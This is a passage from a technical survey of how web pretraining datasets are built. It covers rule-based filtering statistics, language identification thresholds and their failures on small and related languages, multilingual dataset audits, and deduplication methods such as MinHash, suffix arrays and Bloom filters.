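The FineWeb paper also gives two limits for the duplicated-line rule, 10% of characters in the main text and 1% in the appendix. Gowtham and colleagues, who reuse FineWeb's rules, set it at 1%. Anyone rebuilding FineWeb should check the code that Penedo and colleagues released.

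For the Blu-WERP recipe, Gowtham and colleagues counted how many tokens each rule removed from 3.6 billion tokens of jusText output. Gopher's limits on repeated phrases of five to ten words removed 13%, against 0.05% for the common-word rule and 0.02% for the symbol rule. The common-word figure is low partly because jusText had already selected for such words. The shares for all the rules add up to about 109%, so the count must include some tokens more than once, but they still show that the repetition rules removed much more text than the tests for odd characters.

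### The rule stage of Dolma 3

The Olmo team ran its rules over 252.6 billion documents and kept 38.8 billion, a cut of 84.6%. The appendix breaks the work down by step:

| Step | Documents removed (billions) | Share of the pool | Share of computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address filters | 2.3 | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Length | 103.4 | 40.4% | 8.0% |
| Symbols and letters | 56.5 | 22.1% | 4.1% |
| Repetition within a document | 32.1 | 12.5% | 31.4% |
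| Line edits | 7.1 | 2.8% | 10.0% |
| English check | 6.2 | 2.4% | 14.3% |
| Sentence rules | 9.3 | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Quality scoring (labels only) | 0 | 0% | 24.6% |

The line edits remove lines with too many digits or with phrases such as "items in cart", then drop documents with almost no text left. The sentence rules come from another dataset, MADLAD-400. The team tested that dataset's rules separately and kept only the two that improved the data. One drops documents with fewer than five sentences, and the other drops those in which at least a fifth of the sentences are suspect, for instance because they contain many capitalized words.

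The appendix gives the total cut as 84.9%, not 84.6%, because its percentages fit a larger starting count. The table's 216.9 billion removed documents and the appendix's 38.7 billion survivors add up to 255.6 billion, about three billion more than the stated start. The team does not explain the extra documents. According to the appendix, the rules removed 76% of the pool and the English check removed 2.5%. The 76% covers only the address, length, symbol and repetition steps, and the line edits and sentence rules account for the remaining 6% or so.

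These are shares of documents, while the FineWeb and Blu-WERP figures are shares of tokens. The length step removes 40% of documents, but most of them are probably very short and hold a much smaller share of the text.

The whole stage took about 1,030 hours on large rented servers and cost roughly $11,300, or under five cents per million documents. The repetition tests took more than twice as long in total as the English check. They ran on more documents, but they were also slower per document, so the timings do not support the team's remark that the English check is the slowest filter.

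The Olmo team's English check removed only 2.4% of the pool, whereas RefinedWeb's removed about half of its documents. The RefinedWeb team checked language before applying the content rules, while the Olmo team checked it after length and symbol tests that had probably already removed many pages in other languages. For example, a length test that counts words by the spaces between them finds very few in a page of Chinese.

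## Language identification and the datasets beyond English

Developers of English datasets use language identifiers to discard pages in other languages, while developers of multilingual datasets use them to sort pages by language. An error usually removes only a small share of an English dataset's pages, but it can spoil the whole collection for a small language. Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) inspected samples of their own HPLT 3.0, one of the largest multilingual datasets, and found that its Bosnian portion is mostly Serbian.

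### How an identifier scores a page

Many recipes use identifiers built with fastText, an open-source text classifier from Meta. The best known of them, lid.176, covers 176 languages and works in four steps:

1. It splits the text into words and character n-grams, which are short runs of characters. The three-letter runs in "weather" are wea, eat, ath, the and her.
2. Each word and run has a vector, a list of numbers that the program learned from text in known languages. The program averages these into one vector, v, for the whole text.
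3. For each language k, it multiplies v by another learned vector, w_k, to get a raw score: s_k = w_k · v.
4. It converts the raw scores into probabilities: p_k = exp(s_k) / (sum of exp(s_j) over all languages j).

*OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) reports that character runs help most in languages whose words change form a lot. The program's probabilities for all its languages add up to 1, so even a text in a language it was not trained on gets a label, though often with a low score.

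Developers therefore set a threshold, the lowest score at which they accept the label.

| Dataset | Identifier | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | langdetect | 0.99 |
| mC4 | CLD3, from Google | 0.70, for every language |
| CCNet, and LLaMA's web text | fastText | 0.50 |
| RefinedWeb | fastText | 0.65 |
| FineWeb | fastText lid.176 | 0.65 |
| Dolma 3 (for Olmo 3) | fastText | 0.65 |

Different tools produce these scores, so 0.99 from langdetect may not mean the same thing as 0.99 from fastText. Even with one tool, the threshold is a policy choice about which errors to accept. A high threshold removes some unusual but real English. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) point out in *CommonLID* that identifiers do worse on social media text and nonstandard English. A high threshold can therefore also remove English written in Asia and elsewhere. A low threshold admits more non-English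 text and more pages with hardly any sentences.

### Pages that mix languages

All the thresholds in the table apply to whole documents, which is a problem when a page contains two languages. Suppose an identifier distinguishes only English from Welsh. It gives pure English text raw scores of 6 for English and 0 for Welsh, and pure Welsh text the reverse. Because the identifier averages the vectors, a mixed page's scores are an average of these, weighted by how much of its text is in each language.

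| English share of the page | Raw scores (English, Welsh) | Probability of English | Passes 0.50 | Passes 0.65 | Passes 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.0, 0.0 | 0.998 | yes | yes | yes |
| 75% | 4.5, 1.5 | 0.953 | yes | yes | no |
| 55% | 3.3, 2.7 | 0.646 | yes | no | no |
| 25% | 1.5, 4.5 | 0.047 | no | no | no |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from the method. A threshold of 0.65 keeps the second page in the English dataset, including its Welsh paragraphs, and removes the third even if all its text is well written. The fourth page has a Welsh probability of 0.953, so a Welsh dataset with a threshold of 0.70 would accept it, including its English paragraphs.

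Web pages often mix languages. In HPLT 3.0, an average of only 71.5% of the segments in each language's dataset are in that language, although some of the rest are probably short segments that the identifier misclassified. When Ortiz Suarez's team asked native speakers to mark up web pages line by line, it found so many English lines in other languages' pages that it had to filter them out. The phrase "Post a Comment" had five different language labels, including Vietnamese and Swahili.

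Since 2022, OSCAR's pipeline has identified the language of each line and then used those results to label the document. It also puts some pages that mix languages in a separate multilingual set.

### Five multilingual datasets

OSCAR and mC4, the multilingual version of C4, are the oldest of the five main collections. Google followed mC4 with MADLAD-400 in 2023, and Hugging Face released FineWeb2 as the non-English counterpart of FineWeb. HPLT (High-Performance Language Technologies), a European academic consortium, draws on the Internet Archive as well as Common Crawl, so its dataset contains pages that the other four lack.

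Oepen and colleagues counted tokens for three of the collections with one tokenizer, that of Google's Gemma 3 model:

| Dataset | Languages | Identifier | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| mC4 | 101 | CLD3 | not in this count |
| OSCAR | at most 176, varying by release | fastText lid.176 | not in this count |
| MADLAD-400 | 419 | Google's own | 4.4 trillion |
| FineWeb2 | 1,868 pairs of language and script | GlotLID | 4.9 trillion, without English |
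| HPLT 3.0 | almost 200 pairs | OpenLID-v2 | about 30 trillion |

Token counts also depend on the tokenizer. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset* (2025) reports 8 trillion tokens in 193 languages for the previous HPLT release, while Oepen and colleagues count 11.1 trillion in the same release.

Inside each collection, most of the text belongs to a few languages. These are HPLT 3.0's totals for English and seven other European languages:

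| Language | Tokens |
|---|---|
| English | 16 trillion |
| Spanish | 658 billion |
| French | 584 billion |
| Czech | 126 billion |
| Finnish | 73 billion |
| Catalan | 22 billion |
| Basque | 3.2 billion |
| Galician | 3.1 billion |

English has about 5,000 times as much text as Galician. A developer who wanted to train even a small test model on 100 billion tokens of Galician would have to repeat all the Galician text 32 times.

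Galician is far from the smallest of FineWeb2's 1,868 language-script pairs. Only 203 pairs have at least 10,000 documents, and 642 have 100 or fewer. In 70% of the pairs, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Little else may exist online in many of these languages, but the language identifier, GlotLID, adds to the imbalance. It was trained on religious text for most small languages, so it recognizes religious text best.

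FineWeb2 and HPLT 3.0 adjust more of their rules to each language than the older collections, which applied much the same rules to every language. HPLT 3.0 gives each document one score based on features such as its length, unusual characters and the share of text in the expected language, then sorts each language's documents into bands by score.

FineWeb2 and HPLT 3.0 both remove near-copies within each language. They compare documents across all crawls, except that HPLT 3.0 compares English, Russian and Chinese documents only within each crawl because a full comparison would take too much computation. HPLT 2.0 compared documents only within each crawl or collection in every language. This probably explains why *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) found that 17.3% of HPLT 2.0's "cleaned" Somali text consisted of exact duplicates.

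### How FineWeb2 sets its limits

The FineWeb2 team wanted a separate threshold for each language, but there were more than a thousand languages, too many to test. It chose nine (Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish) and trained small models, with 1.46 billion parameters, on text selected at a series of thresholds for each. The best thresholds were above 0.8 for Arabic and Russian and around 0.3 for Swahili. Even at 0.3, the filter removed almost 65% of the documents labeled Swahili.

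From these results the team derived a formula that needs only the distribution of scores in a language:

threshold = median score − one standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9

If a language's scores have a median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the threshold is 0.80. If the median is 0.50 and the standard deviation 0.25, the formula gives 0.25, which the lower limit raises to 0.30. The threshold is therefore lower for languages with low or widely varying confidence scores. This keeps more text in small languages, but it also lets in more text from larger related languages.

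To counter this, the team listed words that are common in one language and rare in all others, and counted the documents that contained none of them. These made up more than 10% of the documents in about a third of the languages. For those languages, the team kept only documents with at least one listed word or a web address that pointed to the language. In a manual check of three languages, the share of correct documents had risen by almost 30% in some of them.

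The heuristic filters needed adjusting too, because Chinese words have fewer characters than English words and German words have more. *FineWeb2* compares several ways to carry an English limit over to another language. The team trained 207 models for these tests and ended up with a different method for each group of rules:

- For FineWeb's own rules, it sets the limit so that it would remove the worst 10% of that language's Wikipedia.
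- For Gopher's rules on length and symbols, it sets the limit so that it would remove the same share of reference text as the original limit removes in English.
- For Gopher's repetition rules, it places the limit the same number of standard deviations from the language's average as in English.

The finished dataset produced better models than earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of 14 languages. Five of the 14 were not used to design the method, so the results in those five are better evidence that it works for other languages. Datasets that specialists built by hand for one language sometimes still produced better models.

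A later comparison in seven European languages was less favorable to FineWeb2. For each language, Oepen and colleagues trained a 2.15-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each of four datasets. MADLAD-400 came first and HPLT 3.0 second, with FineWeb2 and HPLT 2.0 roughly tied behind them. *FineWeb2* had not included MADLAD-400 in its comparisons. The result is surprising because MADLAD-400 is the oldest and smallest of the four. Its Catalan portion has only 10 billion tokens, so the Catalan model was trained on the same text ten times. Oepen and colleagues don't offer an explanation and call for follow-up studies. Their result makes it hard to argue that more text in a language means a better dataset.

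### Small languages beside large ones

A language identifier can be almost perfect and still fill a small language's dataset with errors. Suppose a crawl has a billion English pages and 20,000 pages in a small language. If the identifier finds all 20,000 and mislabels only one English page in 10,000 as the small language, the dataset will also contain 100,000 English pages, and only about 17% of its pages will be in the right language.

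Fedorova and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which a language identifier had a median F1 score of 98% on a benchmark. F1 combines the share of labels that are right with the share of each language's texts that the identifier finds. When people checked the datasets the identifier made from real web pages, the median share of text in the right language was 5%.

Identifying languages is also harder in web text than in benchmark text. Ortiz Suarez's team tested eight identifiers on 373,230 lines from the web in 109 language varieties, labeled mostly by native speakers. GlotLID's average F1 score was 68.6 over the languages it covers, against 96.5 on a standard set of professionally translated sentences. Google's older CLD2 had the best average on the web lines, 79.3, but it covers far fewer of the languages. The test may overstate accuracy, because the team used existing identifiers to find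 pages for its annotators, so text that those programs cannot recognize was rarely included. In a related test on a set of African languages, OpenAI's GPT-5, a large language model that has since been superseded, scored 66.6, while GlotLID scored 90.6.

Closely related languages are the hardest to tell apart. "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem") is correct in both Czech and Slovak, yet an identifier has to choose one. In *CHALIS*, Tichý and Libovický (2026) collected sentences that human annotators accepted in both languages of a pair, and recorded which language each of four identifiers assigned to them.

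| Identifier | Czech | Slovak | Portuguese | Galician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 38% | 62% | 85% | 15% |
| OpenLID | 91% | 9% | 68% | 31% |
| GlotLID | 83% | 17% | 97% | 2% |
| CLD3 | 71% | 21% | 50% | 47% |

The text of *CHALIS* puts both OpenLID and GlotLID above 90% for Czech, but its results table gives 83% for GlotLID. In most rows, the classifiers assign most of the sentences to the larger language. This guess is defensible, since a web sentence that is valid in both languages more often comes from the one with more pages. But across millions of short pages, it consistently mislabels the smaller language's text as the larger one's. The bias is probably weaker for full documents, because the test sentences average only six to eight words and longer pages offer more clues.

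Script also affects language identification. When Tichý and Libovický converted Russian, Ukrainian, Serbian, Bulgarian and Macedonian text from Cyrillic to Latin letters, fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID recognized none of it. All four identifiers they tested failed on Kazakh in Arabic script. Software made these conversions, so they may not match how people type, but the failures suggest that a dataset can lose a language's informal writing if its speakers often switch alphabets.

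The Bosnian error in HPLT 3.0 has a similar cause. OpenLID-v2 recognized Serbian only in Cyrillic, although Serbs also write in the Latin alphabet, so it labeled Latin-script Serbian as Bosnian or Croatian. In samples of HPLT 3.0, between 66% and 75% of the documents labeled Bosnian were in another language.

OpenLID-v2 had no label for computer code, broken characters or unknown languages, so it labelled much of that material as Ligurian, a language of northwestern Italy. Fedorova and colleagues call Ligurian a "trash bin". OpenLID-v3 adds a label for text that is not language and another for Serbian in Latin script.

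HPLT 4.0, the consortium's fourth and final monolingual release, accepts a language label only when OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID both assign it, as Fedorova and colleagues report. This rule produced the fewest false labels across general benchmarks, but it performed poorly on Serbian. Of 110 Serbian documents in Latin script, most of which OpenLID-v2 had wrongly labeled Bosnian, OpenLID-v3 alone recognized half and the agreement rule only 3.6%. The two programs never assigned the same label to the collected posts of Twitter users writing in Bosnian, Croatian or Serbian. HPLT 4.0 may therefore contain very little informal Serbian in Latin script, unless its developers made an exception.

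### What people find when they read the data

The standard audit of such datasets is still *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), which examined about 100 samples from each of 205 language corpora in five collections, including mC4 and OSCAR. More than 8% of the samples were in the wrong language and another 10% were not language at all. Quality was worst for African languages, minority languages similar to a larger neighboring language, and languages in an unusual script. The audit also found that people who did not speak a language could judge its samples nearly as well as people who did, which made such checks practical.

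Google's *MADLAD-400* (2023) describes how its developers checked their own data, often by looking at web addresses, and renamed or merged the datasets for whole languages. Text labeled Dotyali, a language of Nepal, turned out to be mainly garbled PDFs. The developers moved text labeled Chokwe, from southern Africa, into the dataset for Gilbertese, from the Pacific.

Newer datasets have not left these problems behind. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, examined text in Lombard, which about 3.5 million people speak in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. A native speaker read 100 random examples from each dataset:

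| Dataset | Usable Lombard | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| HPLT 3.0 | 12% | Romansh, Ladin, Piedmontese and other languages |
| CulturaX (combines mC4 and OSCAR) | 7% | Wikipedia stubs that bots wrote about towns and stations |
| Glot500 | 45% | boilerplate and text in other languages |

Eastern varieties made up only about 3% of the genuine Lombard in the HPLT sample, so a model trained on this data would learn mainly the western ones. One person judged 100 examples per dataset, so the exact shares are uncertain, but no plausible error is large enough to make a dataset with 12% genuine Lombard usable.

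Results for other languages vary a good deal. *MC²* (2023) reports that 16% of the Uyghur text in CulturaX was Kazakh or Arabic. *GlotCC* (2024), another collection for small languages, reports an average of 93% correct text across 653 languages. Its auditors often did not speak the languages and relied on clues such as addresses and flags, and they left out languages they could not determine. Speakers of 23 languages checked HPLT 3.0 and, for most of those languages, found language errors in at most a few percent of documents. Bosnian and Asturian were the clear exceptions. Judgments of style were much less reliable. One Czech reader called 34% of the texts unnatural, and another only 1%.

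In a language with plenty of web text, spam can be a bigger problem than language identification errors. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, had an AI agent search the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2 for systematic faults, then had a native speaker judge samples without knowing their source. A rule that selected Czech pages labeled as Slovak matched only 0.12% of the documents, and a rule for pages mixing the two languages matched 0.17%. A network of machine-generated pages on free hosting addresses made up 5.32% of the documents and 12.3% of the words. In one 2023 snapshot, its share was 38.7%.

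The network passed every filter because its pages were in fluent Slovak, with an average language score of 0.98, and no page was a near-copy of another. Stricter limits would still have let through 86.6% of the pages. The agent cost less than $3 per run, and its rules check the whole dataset in under a second. But the same model, when simply given 300 documents with low language scores, produced more confirmed rules than any agent run, at less than half the cost.

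All of these audits examine the pages filed under a given label, so they can count Czech pages in the Slovak data but not Slovak pages that the identifier labeled as Czech. Judging by the shared sentences in *CHALIS*, mislabeling Slovak as Czech may well be the more common error. Measuring it would require searching the much larger Czech dataset for Slovak text, which none of these audits did.

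## Deduplication

After the rules and the English check, the Olmo team had 38.7 billion documents for Dolma 3. Two thirds of them were exact copies of others, and about three billion more were near-copies. Nearly every recipe removes some of this repetition, because copies waste computation and lead models to memorize text. But the pages with the most copies tend to be better than average, so removing every copy can make the training text worse.

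### Why the archive repeats itself

Most copies exist because Common Crawl revisits pages that have not changed. According to *Olmo 3*, exact copies within single snapshots made up 24% of the pool, and exact copies across snapshots another 43%.

Copies within a snapshot have several causes. Mirror sites and aggregators republish the same articles, and many sites each fill one template thousands of times with different names or prices. Licenses and legal notices recur across unrelated sites. According to Hugging Face, the crawler also sometimes saves the same page more than once when different links lead to it.

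The Olmo team also collected academic PDFs with its own crawler. After language and spam checks and text extraction, 160 million remained, and the team removed only 2.3% of these as near-copies. The comparable step removed 23% of the web documents, after exact copies had already been removed.

### Hashing whole texts

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number. The same text always gives the same number, and two different texts almost never share one if the number is long enough. The software computes one number per document, groups the documents with equal numbers and keeps one from each group, which avoids comparing billions of documents in pairs.

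This method takes little compute but finds only exact copies. If a page displays the current date, its hash changes with every capture. Some developers therefore hash smaller units, such as paragraphs in CCNet and lines in OSCAR, so that a changed date affects only the unit that contains it.

### MinHash

To find near-copies, developers need a measure of overlap. Most split each document into overlapping runs of five words, called 5-grams, and use the Jaccard similarity:

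J(A, B) = (5-grams that occur in both documents) / (5-grams that occur in at least one)

The sentence "The museum opens at nine and closes at five on weekdays" has 11 words and seven 5-grams. Changing "weekdays" to "Sundays" alters only the last 5-gram, so the two versions share six of eight distinct 5-grams and their Jaccard similarity (J) is 0.75. Changing "and" to "but" in the middle instead alters five of the seven, and J drops to 2/12, or 0.17. In a 1,000-word article, either change would leave J at about 0.99.

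Computing J for every pair among billions of documents is impossible, so developers estimate it with MinHash:

1. The software applies a hash function to every 5-gram in a document and keeps only the smallest result.
2. It repeats this with many different hash functions. Penedo and colleagues used 112 for FineWeb, so each document has a signature of 112 numbers.
3. It divides the signature into bands, in FineWeb's case 14 bands of 8 numbers.
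4. It treats two documents as duplicates if all the numbers in at least one band agree.

Step 1 works because every distinct 5-gram in the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest hash. The documents have the same minimum exactly when that 5-gram occurs in both, which happens with probability J.

Suppose two documents have similarity s, and there are b bands of r numbers. All the numbers in one band agree with probability s^r. No band agrees with probability (1 − s^r)^b, so the software matches the documents with probability

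1 − (1 − s^r)^b

For FineWeb and a similarity of 0.80, s^r is 0.8^8, or 0.168. The chance that a band fails to match is 0.832, the chance that all 14 fail is 0.076, and the chance of a match is about 92%. The same formula gives these probabilities for three datasets:

| Similarity | FineWeb (14 bands of 8) | Dolma 3 (26 bands of 11) | RefinedWeb (450 bands of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 1% | under 0.1% |
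| 0.60 | 21% | 9% | 2% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 41% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 67% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | 99.1% | nearly 100% |

RefinedWeb's settings separate similar from dissimilar documents more sharply, but they require 9,000 hashes per document. Penedo and colleagues accepted more errors near the threshold to save computation and storage.

The matches then form clusters. If A and B both match C, all three belong to one cluster, even if A and B share no band. Long chains of matches can therefore join documents that are not very similar, unless developers check the clusters afterwards. FineWeb keeps one random document from each cluster.

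### Removing repeated passages

MinHash deduplication keeps or drops whole documents, so it doesn't remove a cookie notice repeated on thousands of otherwise different pages. Developers find such passages with suffix arrays or Bloom filters.

A suffix array lists every position in a collection of text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. If the same notice occurs on 40 pages, the positions where it begins are next to one another in the list, so the software only has to compare neighbors and count how many characters they share.

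A Bloom filter is a long row of bits, all initially 0. Several hash functions each map a passage to a bit, and the software sets those bits to 1. If all the bits for a later passage are already 1, the software treats it as a repeat. The filter needs little memory and never misses an exact repeat, but it occasionally flags a new passage because other passages happened to set the same bits. *LSHBloom* (2024) describes a memory-saving method for finding near-copies of documents. In tests on sets of 50,000 documents, the method performed almost as well as standard MinHash, with slightly more false matches.

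Suffix arrays for trillions of tokens are too expensive to build in one piece, so teams split the collection into shards and search each shard separately. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, calculated how this affects repeated passages. They assume that the software deletes every copy of a passage that occurs more than once in a shard. If a passage has C copies, spread at random over N shards, a copy survives only when none of the others is in its shard. The probability of this is (1 − 1/N)^(C − 1). With 100 shards, the results are:

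| Copies in the collection | Chance that each copy survives | Copies left on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 1.98 |
| 10 | 91% | 9.1 |
| 100 | 37% | 37 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.04 |

Sharding is a compromise to save computation, but it leaves passages with a few copies almost untouched while removing mass-produced text completely.

### What the recipes compare

| Dataset | What the developers look for | Method |
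|---|---|---|
| C4 | repeated spans of three sentences | exact matching |
| CCNet | repeated paragraphs | hashes |
| RefinedWeb | near-copies, then passages of more than 50 tokens | MinHash and suffix arrays in 100 separate parts, plus a check for repeated addresses across the parts |
| RedPajama-v2 | exact and near-copies | Bloom filter and MinHash, which only label the documents so that users can decide |
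| Dolma | repeated addresses, documents and paragraphs | Bloom filter |
| FineWeb | near-copies within each snapshot | MinHash |
| DCLM-Baseline | repeated documents and paragraphs | Bloom filter on short runs of words, in separate shards |
| Nemotron-CC | near-copies across all 99 snapshots, then repeated passages | fuzzy matching, then exact matching within eighths of a snapshot |
| Dolma 3 | exact copies, near-copies, then repeated passages | hashes, MinHash and suffix arrays |

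C4 comes from a single snapshot, so Google did not have to decide how to treat copies across snapshots. For later datasets, this choice greatly affects the amount of text. Su and colleagues estimate that removing near-copies across the whole dataset would shrink DCLM-Baseline from 3.8 trillion tokens to 1.0 trillion, and FineWeb-Edu from 1.3 trillion to 0.2 trillion. Their own dataset, Nemotron-CC, has 4.4 trillion tokens of original text after such a removal.

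A small sample of the archive can understate how much text is repeated. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found that near-copies made up 33% of a version of DCLM-Baseline built from a small part of the archive, and 83% of a version built from 20 times as many files. Combining finished datasets adds more copies, as Marin found. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) reports removing 11.6% of its pool's tokens as duplicates.

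### FineWeb's failed attempt to remove every copy

Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face began by assuming that more deduplication is always better. Basic filtering left them with about 36 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots. They ran MinHash from the newest snapshot back to the oldest and removed every document that matched one in a newer snapshot. The oldest snapshots lost as much as 90% of their text, and 4 trillion tokens remained in total. The team then trained a model on 350 billion of these tokens. The model scored barely better than one trained on text with no deduplication, and far below one trained on RefinedWeb.

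The team then examined one of the oldest snapshots, from late 2013. Deduplication across the archive had kept 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. The team removed the copies within the discarded text, which left 171 billion tokens, and trained one model on this text and another on the kept text. The model trained on the discarded text did better. The kept text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. Hugging Face also reports that duplicated lines made up about 1% of the kept text's characters, against 0.6% when the team deduplicated the snapshot separately from the others.

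For example, suppose ten snapshots all contain the same encyclopedia article, and each also contains a different spam page that disappears before the next snapshot. The archive then has ten copies of the article but only one of each spam page.

| Deduplication | Copies of the article | Spam pages | Article's share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within each snapshot | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Across all snapshots | 1 | 10 | 9% |

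Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents that appear in every snapshot. A cluster with fewer than about 100 documents, roughly the number of snapshots, may just be copies of one page that the crawler revisited. Removing the extra copies gives that page the same weight as one crawled only once.

The team therefore deduplicated each snapshot separately. This left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them matched one trained on RefinedWeb. The team also tried four lighter methods across all snapshots, such as keeping one document per address or one copy of each line. Each method removed between 71.5% and 85% of the remaining tokens and lowered the scores.

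These experiments support FineWeb's choice only for short training runs. A sample of 350 billion tokens is less than 2% of the 20 trillion, so it contains few repeated documents. Penedo and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which 100 snapshots were identical. A sample of one billion tokens had almost no repeats, but in a sample of one trillion, most documents appeared several times. Training on 10 trillion tokens would use each document about 50 times.

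Better filtering may also remove the problem, as Hugging Face concedes, because a good quality filter would delete the poor text that deduplication leaves behind. Nemotron-CC's results are consistent with this. Su and colleagues removed near-copies across the whole archive, then sorted the documents by quality. A model trained on a mix built around the resulting dataset scored 53.0% on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, compared with 53.4% when DCLM-Baseline replaced that dataset. However, Nemotron-CC also contains rewritten text, and Su and colleagues did not test deduplication separately.

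### Duplicate counts as a sign of quality

If pages with many copies are better than average, the number of copies is useful information. Fang and colleagues tested this on DCLM-Baseline, which still contains many copies. They drew four samples of 138 billion tokens, each in a different way, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each.

| How the sample was drawn | Average on 22 core tasks | MMLU |
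|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop whole groups of copies, so that the sample repeats as much as the full dataset | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Remove all near-copies first, then draw at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Draw documents at random | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Use only documents with at least seven copies, and keep one of each | 45.8 | 40.0 |

The first row shows that training on many copies hurts performance, with an MMLU score equal to guessing among four answers. The second and third samples both contain few repeats and differ mainly in which documents they include. A document with 20 copies has 20 chances of entering a random sample, but only one after deduplication. The last sample comes from less than 4% of the documents in DCLM-Baseline, yet it matches or beats random sampling on the core tasks.

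The MMLU gap between the second and third rows probably overstates the difference. In models of about 12 billion parameters, training on the original DCLM-Baseline gave an MMLU score only 1.5 points higher than training on another team's deduplicated version (58.3 to 56.8), and a core-task score 1.7 points higher. The smaller models may have been at the stage of training where MMLU scores begin to rise above chance, which would explain why a modest difference in the text had a large effect.

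The copy count is also a weak guide when used alone. Fang and colleagues report scores of 41.7 on the core tasks and 28.5 on MMLU for a sample of the most-copied documents. These scores exactly match the second row above, so one of the two entries may be a mistake. The best result, 46.1 and 46.0, came from ranking documents by copy count and by DCLM's quality classifier score, then ordering them by the worse of the two ranks.

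All of these tests used documents that had already passed DCLM's filters. In unfiltered text, the largest clusters include licenses and spam, and a high count would be a warning sign.

### The case for removing copies

The standard argument for deduplication comes from a 2022 study by Katherine Lee and colleagues. According to the summary in *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing repeated text from the input of finished models, the study found that removing repeated passages cut verbatim memorization about tenfold. Deduplication also reduced the overlap between training and test data, which can make a model look better than it is. Later work that *Merlin* cites found that memorization rises with the number of copies, and that near-copies contribute about 0.8 times as much as exact ones. Memorization matters for privacy and copyright because users can sometimes extract the memorized text. Benchmarks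 such as those of Fang and colleagues do not measure memorization.

Copies also waste computation, and the amount wasted depends on how many times each document is repeated. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models in which repeated documents always supplied 10% of the training tokens. They varied the number of repeats, for example 1% of the training tokens repeated 10 times or 0.01% repeated 1,000 times. An intermediate number of repeats did the most damage. The largest model, with 344 million parameters, did worst at about 155 repeats, where it predicted new text only as well as a model trained without repeats on 67% of the computation, a loss of 33%. The smallest, with 34 million parameters, did worst at about 1,400 repeats and lost 19%.

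The most harmful number of repeats fell almost in proportion as models grew. If the trend continued, it would be about eight for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is 20 times larger than any model in the study. Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against using the trend for exact predictions. Still, the trend is a reason to doubt that clusters of fewer than 100 copies are harmless in a long training run on a dataset like FineWeb.

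The evidence that duplicate counts can indicate quality is compatible with the evidence that training on duplicates is wasteful. A high count can help developers choose a document without training the model on every copy.

### The three stages of Dolma 3

The Olmo team removed almost all repetition so that it could later repeat only documents of its own choosing. *Olmo 3* reports these results:

| Stage | Documents before | Documents after | Removed |
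|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 38.7 billion | 12.8 billion | 67% of documents |
| Near-copies | 12.8 billion | 9.8 billion | 23% of documents |
| Repeated passages | 9.8 billion | 9.7 billion | 14% of the text, in bytes |

Before running MinHash, the team computed a 128-bit hash of each document and removed exact copies, first within each snapshot and then across all 104. MinHash would also have caught these copies, but hashing whole texts takes much less compute.

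To find near-copies, the team split the documents into 32 shards and ran MinHash on each. It then computed the actual Jaccard similarity of every pair in each cluster, which removes the false matches that chains of similar documents can create. Clusters of 500 or more documents had too many pairs to compare, so the team used a stricter MinHash on them, with 200 bands of 31 numbers. It kept the most recently crawled document from each final cluster.

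In the last stage, the software searched for sequences of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 English words, that occurred more than once in a shard. Cutting only these sequences can leave short fragments between them, so the team deleted an entire span if repeated sequences stood at both ends and covered at least 80% of it. The main text of *Olmo 3* says that the procedure preserves at least one copy of each repeated passage, but the appendix contradicts this, saying that the team removed every copy outside such spans.

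The three stages together removed 75% of the documents and left 36.5 trillion bytes of text. They also discarded the count of how many copies each document had, which the Olmo team regards as a weak sign of quality. The team relies on a quality classifier instead.

### Rare text and boilerplate

Deduplication removes copies of repeated documents, so unique documents make up a larger share of the dataset. This applies equally to a short-lived personal blog and a page of keyword spam, and only a later quality filter can separate them.

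Distinctive text is more likely to be lost when it makes up a small part of a page. Suppose two pages contain the same 1,000-word legal notice, each followed by a different 50-word message. Their Jaccard similarity is 0.91, and FineWeb's settings would almost certainly match them, so one of the messages would be lost. If the shared notice has 300 words and each page adds 700 words of its own, the similarity is 0.17. Both pages are then kept, and so are both copies of the notice unless the recipe also removes repeated passages.

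Wang and colleagues examined the repetition that remains after MinHash deduplication. Sentences that occurred only once made up 42.9% of the text, those with two to four copies 23.9%, and those with more than 20 copies 16.7%. The most frequent passages were mostly templates, menus, copyright notices and advertisements. Passages with few copies were more often ordinary paragraphs, quotations or different versions of the same text.

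They therefore decide how many copies of a passage to keep based on its frequency and length. Under their settings, a 100-character sentence that occurs 10 times may keep seven copies, and one that occurs 1,000 times keeps one. A passage of 512 characters or more also keeps one copy, however often it occurs. The software deletes extra copies only where it would remove at least 100 consecutive characters, to avoid leaving many small gaps in documents.

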